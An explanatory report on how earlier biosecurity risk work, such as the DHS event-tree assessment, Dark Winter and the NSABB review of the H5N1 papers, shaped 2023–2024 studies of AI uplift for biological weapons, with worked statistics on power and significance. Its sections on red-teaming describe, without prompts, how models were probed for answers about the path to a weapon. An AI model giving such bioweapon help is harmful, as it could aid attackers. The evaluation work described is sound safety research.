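# How biosecurity risk assessment shaped the first studies of AI and biological weapons

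## What an uplift study measures, and the biosecurity terms it uses

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. In 2023 and 2024 a handful of organisations ran the first such studies on biological weapons, alongside simpler tests of what chatbots could tell an attacker. They tested large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Specialists in biological risk had already spent many years on related problems, such as which experiments to restrict and how a terrorist group might plan an attack, and some of them helped design the AI studies.

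Five organisations appear repeatedly in this history. Gryphon Scientific is a US biosecurity consultancy that had earlier analysed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. RAND is a non-profit research institute with a long record in defence studies. Anthropic develops the Claude models and OpenAI the GPT models. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a US federal advisory committee on biological research that could be misused. According to NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board's latest charge extends to AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

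A chatbot can give an attacker useful information, but so can a library, so researchers in 2023 and 2024 asked whether chatbots offered more than existing sources. RAND's report on its experiment, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), asked whether LLMs offer "meaningfully more useful or actionable information than otherwise is available online". OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) also used the internet as its baseline. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), given as evidence to a US Senate forum, shows the reason for the comparison most clearly. Casagrande reported that his team had drawn accurate and detailed answers from LLMs at every step of the path to a weapon, but conceded that this alone could not show an advantage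 over a search engine.

RAND found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without an LLM, and OpenAI found small gains that were not significant either. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. In 2025, two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, argued the opposite for newer systems in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

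### The vocabulary of biological risk

Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release in work with pathogens. Biosecurity means preventing theft or deliberate misuse of pathogens, equipment and biological knowledge. The World Health Organization draws roughly this distinction in the glossary of its *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), and lists information, skills and data among the things biosecurity protects. Biosecurity therefore extends to chatbots, which hold no pathogens but can supply information. Farmers and ecologists use "biosecurity" to mean the control of invasive species and modified organisms. AI developers sometimes blur the terms too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote of "biosafety evaluations" in a December 2024 brief that was largely about deliberate misuse.

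Biodefense is a state's work to assess, detect and respond to biological threats, and it can cover more than weapons. For example, the US government's biodefense science board also advises on naturally occurring infectious disease, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*.

Dual-use research has a legitimate scientific purpose but could be misused to threaten public health or national security. This paraphrases the definition in NSABB's 2004 founding charter, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. Much of biology would fit that definition, so US policy singles out a smaller class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results could be applied directly to cause serious harm. WHO prefers the term "high-consequence research" and treats "dual-use research" and "DURC" as alternative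 names for it.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) describes many types. One is a data hazard, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. Another is an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing out the ones that matter. Attention hazards are directly relevant to chatbot studies because someone planning an attack has a lot of information to search, and a tool or publication that narrows the search may help even if every fact in it was already online. They are also a reason for researchers to keep their test questions private. OpenAI withheld its task list and built each task around a different biological agent so that no participant would learn one complete process.

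Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. In laboratory work, much of it concerns what to do when a step fails, and the Frontier Model Forum defines it for testing purposes as the knowledge needed to troubleshoot a step. A person who lacks it may be unable to carry out even a correct written procedure. OpenAI tried to measure some of it with a "completeness" score, which graders based on whether an answer included the tacit information needed for each key step. Because the answers were written, the score could cover only the part of the skill that people can put into words.

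### Uplift as a difference between two groups

In its simplest form, uplift is a subtraction:

**Uplift = mean score with AI and the internet − mean score with the internet alone**

In an invented example, eight people each write a plan for a harmless task. Four of them, chosen at random, have a chatbot and the internet, and the other four have only the internet. A marker who does not know who had the chatbot scores each plan from 1 to 10. The plans written with the chatbot score 5, 6, 7 and 8, a mean of 6.5. The others score 3, 4, 5 and 6, a mean of 4.5. The uplift is the difference between the two means, which is 2 points.

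Researchers call drawing lots "random assignment." If the first four had volunteered for the chatbot, they might have been the keener or more experienced planners, and that could explain the 2 points. A lottery removes any systematic link between skill and access, but the groups can still differ by chance. In a group of four, one person who scores 9 where another would have scored 5 raises the mean by a whole point. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to an LLM in their own experiment.

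The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large. Suppose the chatbot made no difference, so that each person would have scored the same in either group. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and in 5 of them the chatbot group comes out at least 2 points ahead. The p-value is therefore 5/70, or about 0.07. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant, although 2 points on a ten-point scale looks like a lot. This p-value is not the probability that the chatbot made no difference, and a result that is not significant does not show that the chatbot had no effect.

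How much a non-significant result shows depends on the study's statistical power, the probability that it will reach significance if an effect of a given size is real. If the true uplift is 1 point and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a one-sided test (one that looks only for improvement) with four people in each group would detect the uplift about one time in six. With 25 in each group, it would do so a little over half the time. Reaching 80 percent, a common target, takes about 50 in each group. Studies with many outcomes need even more people. Twenty comparisons at the 0.05 level will produce one false positive on average even if the AI has no effect, so analysts use a stricter threshold for each comparison, which reduces power.

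Biology studies have a further constraint on their size, because each new participant is one more person who has spent hours researching how to make a weapon. OpenAI gave information hazards, along with cost and time, as a reason for stopping at 100 participants, and acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. A drug trial that lacks statistical power can usually recruit more patients, but doing so here would increase the information hazard.

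Researchers disagree about where to set the significance threshold and whether to use one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. No result in the eight-person example could meet that threshold, since even a perfect separation of the groups gives a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. OpenAI was concerned instead about missing a dangerous model, which is the more serious mistake for a study meant as a "tripwire". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for replacing hypothesis tests in uplift studies with a rich description of how people use the system, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer.

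That last argument seems right for a team that wants to understand its product. It is weaker when a developer has adopted a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, because someone must then decide whether the model has crossed it. The 0.005 rule also looks poorly suited to that decision, at least while samples stay small, because nearly every model would be judged below the threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, offers a more modest remedy. It recommends that researchers state what effects their study had the power to detect, so that readers can tell "no large uplift" from "no uplift".

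*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift", because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. A chatbot that invents facts could leave its users worse off, making the measured difference negative. The assumption can also affect the analysis, as it did when OpenAI chose one-sided tests. Organisations also use the word differently. The same paper describes OpenAI as applying it to changes between model versions, though OpenAI's January 2024 study used it for differences between groups of people.

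The baseline is hard to hold fixed. Search engines now include AI-written answers, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes, and people in the control group may use a chatbot at home. OpenAI told its control group that any use of generative AI, including search engines' AI features, would disqualify them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the methodological problems of such trials in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. What ordinary people can already do with AI also keeps changing while a trial runs. Even when the comparison is clean, it is unclear how far the result applies outside the study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded after its work on a randomised trial in biology that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

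### Three activities called red-teaming

Red-teaming means having people act as an adversary to find weaknesses or judge what a real one could do. In this field, the term covers three different activities.

One method is to probe a model with questions. In Gryphon's work for Anthropic, specialists wrote several dozen questions covering the route to a biological weapon, put them to the model and judged the answers. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, Casagrande's team asked each one at least ten times. This method shows what a model can produce, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot give an uplift figure.

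In an attacker role-play, people receive a goal, a budget and a deadline and plan as a terrorist cell might, and experts judge the plan. Mouton and colleagues did this with small teams, but they also randomly assigned some teams to work without an LLM, which is not normally part of a role-play. The Frontier Model Forum lists their RAND report as both a red-team evaluation and a controlled study, whereas the 2026 guidelines define red-teaming as an activity that does not randomise participants. Mouton and colleagues valued variety among their red teams because real attackers are varied and inventive, but variety also widens the spread of scores, which lowers the statistical power of the comparison between teams with and without an LLM.

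The name also covers tests of real defences, in which a team with permission tries to get past guards, alarms or screening procedures. These tests show whether the defences hold. Neither of the other exercises tests a physical safeguard, so a plan that experts rate highly on paper might still fail against one.

### Judging influence between fields

A shared term such as "red-teaming" does not show that AI researchers learned the practice from biodefense, so this report uses three grades of evidence for claims of influence.

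The strongest evidence of influence is a documented link: a contract, a citation or a stated method. OpenAI's account of its study documents several links to biosecurity practice. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the scoring rubrics, and gave participants training that covered the seven experimental effects under the US policy on dual-use research of concern. For RAND's study, the stated method points to a different field. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their method with the social sciences, and any account of where the design came from has to start with that statement.

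The presence of the same people in both fields is weaker evidence, though still informative. Casagrande ran Gryphon and is also a named author on OpenAI's study. He very likely drew on his experience, but readers can't tell from his name on the paper which design choices were his, or which of them he would have made without a background in biosecurity.

Resemblance alone is the weakest grade of evidence that biosecurity analysis influenced the AI studies. If an older biosecurity analysis and a chatbot study both measure a risk against a baseline, the AI researchers could have taken the idea from medicine, where researchers test drugs against placebos, or from a first course in statistics. A shared feature counts for very little when any competent experimenter would have arrived at it, and for more when it is unusual, such as a particular way of dividing an attack into stages.

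## Biodefense red teams and bioterrorism risk models, 1990s to 2019

Governments have had few biological attacks to learn from, and the known attempts had different results. Between 1990 and 1995, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin, which killed a dozen people when members released it in the Tokyo subway. Leitenberg (2018) reports in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that the group also tried to acquire biological agents during those years and failed. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States.

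To make up for their limited experience with biological attacks, US agencies set up their own production site and rehearsed the response to a fictional epidemic. Later they asked experts to estimate the probability of each step of an attack.

### A trial production site and a rehearsed epidemic

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, ran the trial now known as Project Bacchus. Bacchus is an acronym for "Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures". A signature is any sign that could reveal a hidden site to an outside observer. DTRA wanted to know how hard and costly it would be to equip a site for making a biological agent, and whether sensors could then detect the work inside.

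Public accounts disagree on the project's dates and cost. The *Nevada Test Site* page of GlobalSecurity, a defence information group, puts the start in 1997 and the cost at roughly $1 million. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) gives 1998 to 2000 and $1.6 million. Both describe two runs, which AlterNet places in November 1999 and August 2000. The team worked in a disused recreation hall on the Nevada Test Site, bought its equipment on the open market, and grew harmless bacteria that stood in for anthrax.

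Bacchus is fairly good evidence that the price and availability of equipment would not stop a competent group, but much weaker evidence about people without training. DTRA's spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, told AlterNet that the work took some technical knowledge and that someone without a technical background, like her, would find it difficult. She would not say how many people had taken part. The team worked inside a guarded government reservation, with no need to hide from neighbours or the police, and it never handled a dangerous pathogen or released anything. Whether the sensors detected the site, the question that gave the project its name, remains classified.

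Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise about the aftermath of an attack, in which participants made decisions as the organisers described the crisis to them. Four organisations held it at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president and other former officials playing the National Security Council. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) explained in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that its designers wanted to examine the problems that senior policymakers would face.

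The scenario began with 3,000 people infected with smallpox in three cities and about 12 million doses of vaccine available. By the thirteenth day of the game, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). State and federal players argued over who controlled the vaccine and whether to isolate whole areas. Several of them found that they knew little about their own options.

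The scale of the epidemic in the Dark Winter exercise depended heavily on the assumption that each patient would infect ten others. The designers took that rate from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, but some critics put the historical average nearer to three. If nobody intervenes, 3,000 first cases lead to 30,000 new ones at the higher rate and 9,000 at the lower, so the assumed rate strongly affected whether the players could contain the outbreak. The designers did not offer their figures as predictions, and the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* (2001) describes the modelling inputs as fictional.

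The Dark Winter scenario assumed that terrorists had smallpox, so the exercise could not show whether they were able to obtain it. That limit was easy to forget after September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing soon after the attacks, according to the University of Pittsburgh magazine Pitt Med. An exercise can leave a strong impression that an attack is likely even though its designers only assumed one.

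Red-teaming lets attackers as well as defenders make choices, whereas in a scripted exercise only the defenders do. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) recommended red-teaming to the US government for that reason, and described it as a fairly cheap way for officials to discover what they have overlooked about an opponent. The report's committee of scientists wanted players who knew the adversary's culture, tactics and beliefs well. The committee also recognized that each game produces only one outcome, so judging the variation takes many independent runs. RAND would meet the same difficulty when it used red teams to test chatbots. A red team can also expose a weakness without showing whether the money would be better spent fixing something else.

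### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment as an event tree

Officials who had to divide a budget among vaccines, detectors and other defences wanted a ranking of threats. A 2004 presidential directive called for a new assessment of biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. Battelle, a research contractor, carried out the assessment and ranked 28 biological agents by how many deaths analysts expected each to cause.

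The method came from nuclear engineering, where analysts estimate the chance that a chain of equipment failures will end in a reactor accident. They draw the possibilities as an event tree. Each branching point is an event, each branch is one way it could turn out, and each branch has a probability that may depend on what happened earlier. A complete path from the first event to the last is a scenario. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path:

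**Probability of a scenario = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

Analysts multiply the probability of completing each scenario by its expected harm, then add up the results for all scenarios involving the same agent. In a hypothetical tree with three steps, the probabilities of success might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the probability of completing all three is 0.1. If completion would cause 200 casualties, this scenario adds 20 expected casualties to the agent's total.

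The same arithmetic shows where a chatbot's help would matter most. If its advice raised the chance of success at the middle step from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of completing the chain would rise by half, from 0.10 to 0.15. Equally good advice about a step that attackers already complete 95 percent of the time could raise the chance of completing the chain by only about a twentieth.

The real tree had 17 stages, running from the decision to attack to the detection of the event. Some stages represented the attacker's choices and others the defenders' chances to intervene. The National Research Council committee reported that the tree for a single agent could contain up to 192,928 scenarios. Very few of the probabilities could be estimated from data, so DHS obtained them from experts, a procedure called elicitation. The experts gave a spread of plausible values for each probability, and the software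 drew from those spreads 500 times per agent to produce an average and a range.

The committee thought much of this detail was wasted. It showed that replacing each spread with its average would leave the analysis unchanged. It also found that the disease transmission models needed data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list, so their precision was illusory. DHS had then rescaled the results so that the average risks of all 28 agents added up to 1, without disclosing the number it had divided by. A reader could learn that one agent posed twice the risk of another, but not whether either risk was large enough to justify spending money on it.

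### Attackers who adapt

The National Research Council committee's main objection was that terrorists choose how to attack, whereas a reactor valve fails by accident. Terrorists can look for weak points and change their plans when they see a new defence. The committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An abstract example shows what difference this makes. An attacker has two options, A, which succeeds with probability 0.4, and B, which succeeds with probability 0.3. A new defence cuts A to 0.1 and leaves B alone. Suppose the analyst treats the attacker's choice as a coin toss:

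**Before: (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35**

**After: (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.20**

An attacker who picks the better option chooses A before the defence exists and B afterwards, so the risk falls from 0.4 to 0.3. In the coin-toss model it falls by 0.15, which overstates the benefit of the defence by half. The model also understates the risk both with and without the defence.

Five committee members made the case more plainly in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that if analysts had applied the DHS method to the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and of weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is a little unfair, since multiplying by a small probability is correct when an event really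 is unlikely. But it does show that the attackers chose their target and weapon together, for the effect they expected, which separately estimated probabilities can easily miss.

The committee proposed three replacements. The first was a decision tree, which selects the option that serves the attacker best. The second was a defender-attacker-defender model, which adds the order of moves: the government invests, the attacker observes the investment and picks a target, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The third used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. The committee advised against basing any decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

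DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. It said its intelligence experts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had argued at a 2007 meeting that experts could do this. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the rankings.

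Its best argument was that a model in which attackers always choose the most damaging option assumes they can identify that option, which the US government could not always do even after years of sophisticated modelling. In the example above, an attacker who does not know about the new defence will still choose A, and the risk will fall from 0.4 to 0.1. If the attacker learns of the defence half the time, the risk falls to 0.2. The "best option" figure of 0.3 is therefore the cautious estimate, and it is accurate only for a well-informed attacker.

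That argument does not make fixed probabilities a sound way to compare defences. An expert who expected the attacker to switch could shift the odds from A to B by hand, and the event tree would then give the right answer of 0.3. But someone would have to ask the experts again for each defence, and the DHS model had thousands of conditional probabilities for each agent. DHS said it had already built several of the committee's recommendations into its 2008 assessment. Parnell and colleagues replied that none of the changes would change their judgment of the method.

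Tests that give people a fixed task also leave out this kind of adaptation. They can measure how much an AI system improves performance on that task, but not whether it would lead an attacker to choose a different one.

### Rating techniques as they spread

By the late 2010s the Defense Department had a different worry, synthetic biology, which is the design and modification of organisms with engineering methods. It was changing what an attacker might be able to do, and a fixed list of known agents could not cover the new possibilities. The department asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a way to judge new capabilities as they appeared.

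The resulting framework, in the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), has four factors:

- **Usability of the technology:** how mature and accessible the underlying methods are.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether the capability could produce an effective weapon.
- **Requirements of actors:** the skills and resources an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** what defenders could do to prevent an attack or limit its effects.

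The committee assessed each capability factor by factor, then ranked them all by relative concern. Re-creating known pathogenic viruses ranked among the highest, mainly because the technology was already usable. Gene drives, which spread a trait through a population over many generations, ranked last because human generations are too long for them to be a practical weapon. For most capabilities, the committee also identified the bottleneck and the scientific developments that might remove it.

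This exercise was more modest than the DHS assessment. A qualitative ranking avoids the false precision of thousands of guessed probabilities, but it does not show how much more dangerous one capability is than another. The committee called its ranking a snapshot in time. The list of bottlenecks was probably more useful, since it gave later analysts something definite to check.

Gryphon Scientific tried to measure how quickly such bottlenecks disappear. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, Jackson, Sumner and colleagues (2019) traced the histories of 22 laboratory techniques first described between 1937 and 2012. DHS paid for the work through Battelle, and Casagrande was a co-author. For each technique, the team recorded when other laboratories first reproduced it, when companies began to sell kits or offer it as a service, and when universities taught it in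 practical classes. They also judged when it needed only "low" skill, meaning no training beyond secondary-school biology.

Other laboratories typically reproduced a new technique within a year. It took a median of 13 years to reach the low-skill stage and 12 to reach the equivalent stage for money. Newer techniques got there faster, so the team fitted an exponential curve to the data and extended it forward. Its forecasts for the low-skill stage correspond roughly to this formula:

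**Years to low skill ≈ 4.3 × e^(−0.0265 × (year of invention − 2020))**

The predicted wait shrinks by about 2.6 percent for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 26 years. The forecast for a technique invented in 2020 is 4.3 years for skill and 3.9 for money, and for one invented in 2030 it is 3.3 and 3.0. The study's headline figure of "less than 4.5 years" is therefore an extrapolation, and is about a third of the median the team observed.

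Jackson and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the extrapolation. A technique invented in 2012 can appear in a 2019 data set as easy to use only if it became so within seven years, so slower techniques of the same age are missing. The team considered this a minor problem because the trend held over the whole period. They also noted that gaps in the records would have the opposite effect, making techniques seem to spread more slowly than they did.

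The team's data suggest that the problem may not be minor. Five of the 22 techniques have no low-skill date, so that calculation leaves them out. Two of the five are genome-editing methods from 2001 and 2010, while CRISPR, a 2012 method famous for being easy, is included with a wait of four years. If the 2001 method had not reached the low-skill stage by 2019, its wait was at least 18 years, and including it would flatten the curve. It is hard to doubt that techniques have generally become easier, but the speed of that change is much less certain.

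Another objection concerned the word "democratization." Beumer (2021) argued in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* that democracy means giving the public a say in which technologies scientists develop, not making technologies widely available. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had used the word only in its dictionary sense of making something available to all.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

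A deeper objection was that people with access to a technique may still be unable to use it. Two scholars of weapons programmes, Kathleen Vogel in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), had already criticised threat assessments that concentrated on materials and published methods. Ouagrham-Gormley argued that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making biological weapons. This knowledge often passes from one colleague to another, and no single person in a large project has all of it. Secrecy therefore hinders the work by separating people who need to learn from one another.

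Project Bacchus fits this argument better than its cost figures might suggest, since the equipment was easy to buy and the spokeswoman said an ordinary person would lack the technical knowledge. The objection also applies to how Gryphon measured skill. Jackson and colleagues took a technique's use in school or university classes as evidence that people with few resources could perform it. But a student in a practical class has a working laboratory, a tested procedure and a teacher who can see what went wrong, and these supply much of the tacit knowledge that an isolated group would lack.

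Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. The group had money and members with scientific training, and it made a chemical weapon, but its biological work failed. That failure may reflect a lack of laboratory skill, but it could have other causes. Leitenberg describes a group that could not acquire biological agents, whereas other histories describe releases of bacteria that harmed nobody. If the group failed mainly because it lacked a suitable agent to start with, the case is weaker evidence about laboratory skill than writers on tacit knowledge have tended to assume. Poor management could also explain much of the failure.

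The reply to Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley is that technology gradually lowers such barriers. A commercial kit incorporates some of its maker's skill, and a service company does the work for customers who may have none. Jackson and colleagues found that the arrival of service companies was speeding up faster than any other milestone, and they forecast that such companies would appear 2.2 years after the invention of a technique in 2020. The National Academies committee likewise expected synthetic biology to widen the range of people who could engineer pathogens, and it noted that some newer methods might let them overcome a barrier with less explicit knowledge.

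The two sides disagree partly because Gryphon measured single techniques, while Ouagrham-Gormley was concerned with whole projects, in which many techniques have to work one after another. In an invented project with five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of finishing is about 0.03. A kit that makes one step certain raises that chance only to 0.06, so a technique can become easy without making the project easy. Raising every step to 0.8 would lift the chance of finishing to 0.33, about ten times the original chance.

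A kit helps with the step it was made for, while a chatbot can offer advice at every step, including when something goes wrong, so it could in principle have the second kind of effect. Researchers later began to run laboratory trials to test whether written advice can replace hands-on laboratory practice.

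## Oversight of dual-use research, 2001 to 2014

If a published method can help even an attacker who lacks the original scientists' tacit knowledge, governments have a reason to examine some experiments before publication, and perhaps before the work begins. A 2001 journal article, which anyone could read, illustrated the problem. Australian scientists who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control wild mice reported that their modified mousepox virus had instead killed the animals, including many vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox.

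### The Fink report and a new advisory board

After the attacks of 2001, Congress passed two laws, one that year and one in 2002, that restricted who could possess certain dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, and required laboratories to register and guard them. Neither law dealt with what researchers might learn from their experiments. A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed that subject in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It found that no national or international body had the authority to judge, before an experiment began, whether the potential for misuse outweighed the benefits.

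Fink's committee said that informed scientists should discuss seven classes of experiment before anyone carries them out, or at least publishes them in full. The classes ranged from making a vaccine ineffective to turning a pathogen into a weapon. The list covered only microbes and their products, and only work that was feasible at the time or would be soon, and the committee expected it to grow.

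The committee wanted to use an existing system for the review. About 400 institutions, most of them universities, had biosafety committees that checked genetic engineering experiments under NIH rules. Researchers already filled in a form for these committees, and the Fink report proposed adding a question about whether they thought their project belonged to one of the seven classes. The biosafety committee would then weigh benefits against dangers and refer difficult cases to a national committee at NIH. Fink's committee wanted the review to happen early because scientists often describe their results to colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a paper.

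*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee, recommended leaving decisions about publication to scientists and journals. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and classification was to be the only means of controlling it. The committee supported that principle and opposed an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It believed that vague limits would discourage scientists from doing biodefense research, which it considered a greater danger than the occasional publication of a harmful result.

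The committee also proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense, made up of scientists and security experts, which could advise on particular manuscripts if asked. The government created the board in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The proposal for local review took ten years to become federal policy, which required institutions to check experiments for misuse.

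### The dispute over two bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the government asked NSABB to review two unpublished papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, both funded by NIH, had made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but about 60 percent of those with a known infection had died.

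The board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. Board members explained it in a January 2012 article, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints along with the official statements. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and argued that the world could benefit from knowing that H5N1 might adapt to mammals without knowing how to make it do so. That same month, flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days.

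The board's plan required a way to send the full papers to people with a legitimate use for them, such as laboratories tracking the virus in countries where it was circulating. In February, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to consider this, and they concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. Nobody had a system for sharing the details securely, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly across so many countries and legal systems. Some of them added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details anyway, because the methods were not new. This argument concerns how much the papers would add to an attacker's existing abilities, which is also what an uplift study measures. It is much stronger if the attacker is an expert virologist than if the attacker has less training.

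NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of H5N1 and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and vaccine choice, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

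The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted its benefits. Viruses in nature might not evolve along the path seen in the laboratory, so looking for these particular mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Part of the disagreement was factual. The majority did not believe that either team had made a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the strain it came from, and in January the board members' own article had said much the same of one team's virus. The Geneva participants had noted that neither study was designed to measure pathogenicity, which may explain why 18 experts disagreed about Fouchier's virus even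 after reading his manuscript and questioning him.

Board member Michael Osterholm and federal officials also quarrelled over procedure. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported that Osterholm, in a leaked letter, charged federal officials with planning the March meeting to produce a reversal. (Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge point by point and said Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, since some of what the board heard was secret.

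NIH Director Francis Collins accepted the board's new advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he cited the results' value for public health and noted that the Dutch government was reviewing Fouchier's work separately. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The 2012 and 2014 policies

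NSABB had complained that a finished manuscript is the wrong place to discover a dual-use problem. On the day its March meeting began, the government issued a policy intended to find such problems earlier. The U.S. government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) told federal agencies to search the research they funded or conducted for projects that met three conditions:

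1. The project involves at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, all of them select agents. Anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu are on the list.
2. It produces, aims to produce or can reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects.
3. It meets the definition of DURC, meaning that direct misuse of the results could cause serious, widespread harm.

The seven effects, in which OpenAI's study participants would later receive training, are largely a rearrangement of the Fink report's seven classes:

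| Effect in the 2012 and 2014 policies | Closest class in the Fink report |
|---|---|
| Makes the agent's consequences more harmful | Increasing virulence |
| Disrupts immunity or immunization without a clinical or agricultural justification | Making a vaccine ineffective |
| Makes the agent resist drugs or evade detection | Drug resistance; evading detection |
| Makes the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate | Increasing transmissibility; weaponization |
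| Changes which hosts or tissues the agent infects | Altering host range |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | None |
| Re-creates an extinct or eradicated agent on the list | None of its own; smallpox synthesis came under weaponization |

The larger change was that the policy applied the effects only to the 15 listed agents, whereas Fink's committee had applied its classes to microbes in general.

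When an agency found a project that met all three conditions, it had to assess its risks and benefits and agree a risk-mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The plan could change the experiment's design, add safety or security measures, or specify how and when the researchers would communicate their results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

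The U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) added a review by the institutions themselves, starting in September 2015. It works as follows:

1. The lead researcher reports any work with a listed agent to the institution's review committee, and says whether any of the seven effects applies.
2. The committee, which has at least five members and excludes anyone involved in the project, confirms the agent and makes the final decision about the effects.
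3. If at least one effect applies, the committee assesses the risks and decides whether the project is DURC. The institution reports the answer to the funding agency within 30 days, even if it is no.
4. For DURC, the committee also considers the benefits and drafts a risk-mitigation plan. The institution has 90 days from the committee's decision to submit the draft, and the agency has another 60 to finalise it.
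5. The research should not go ahead until the agency has approved the plan. The committee then reviews the plan at least once a year.

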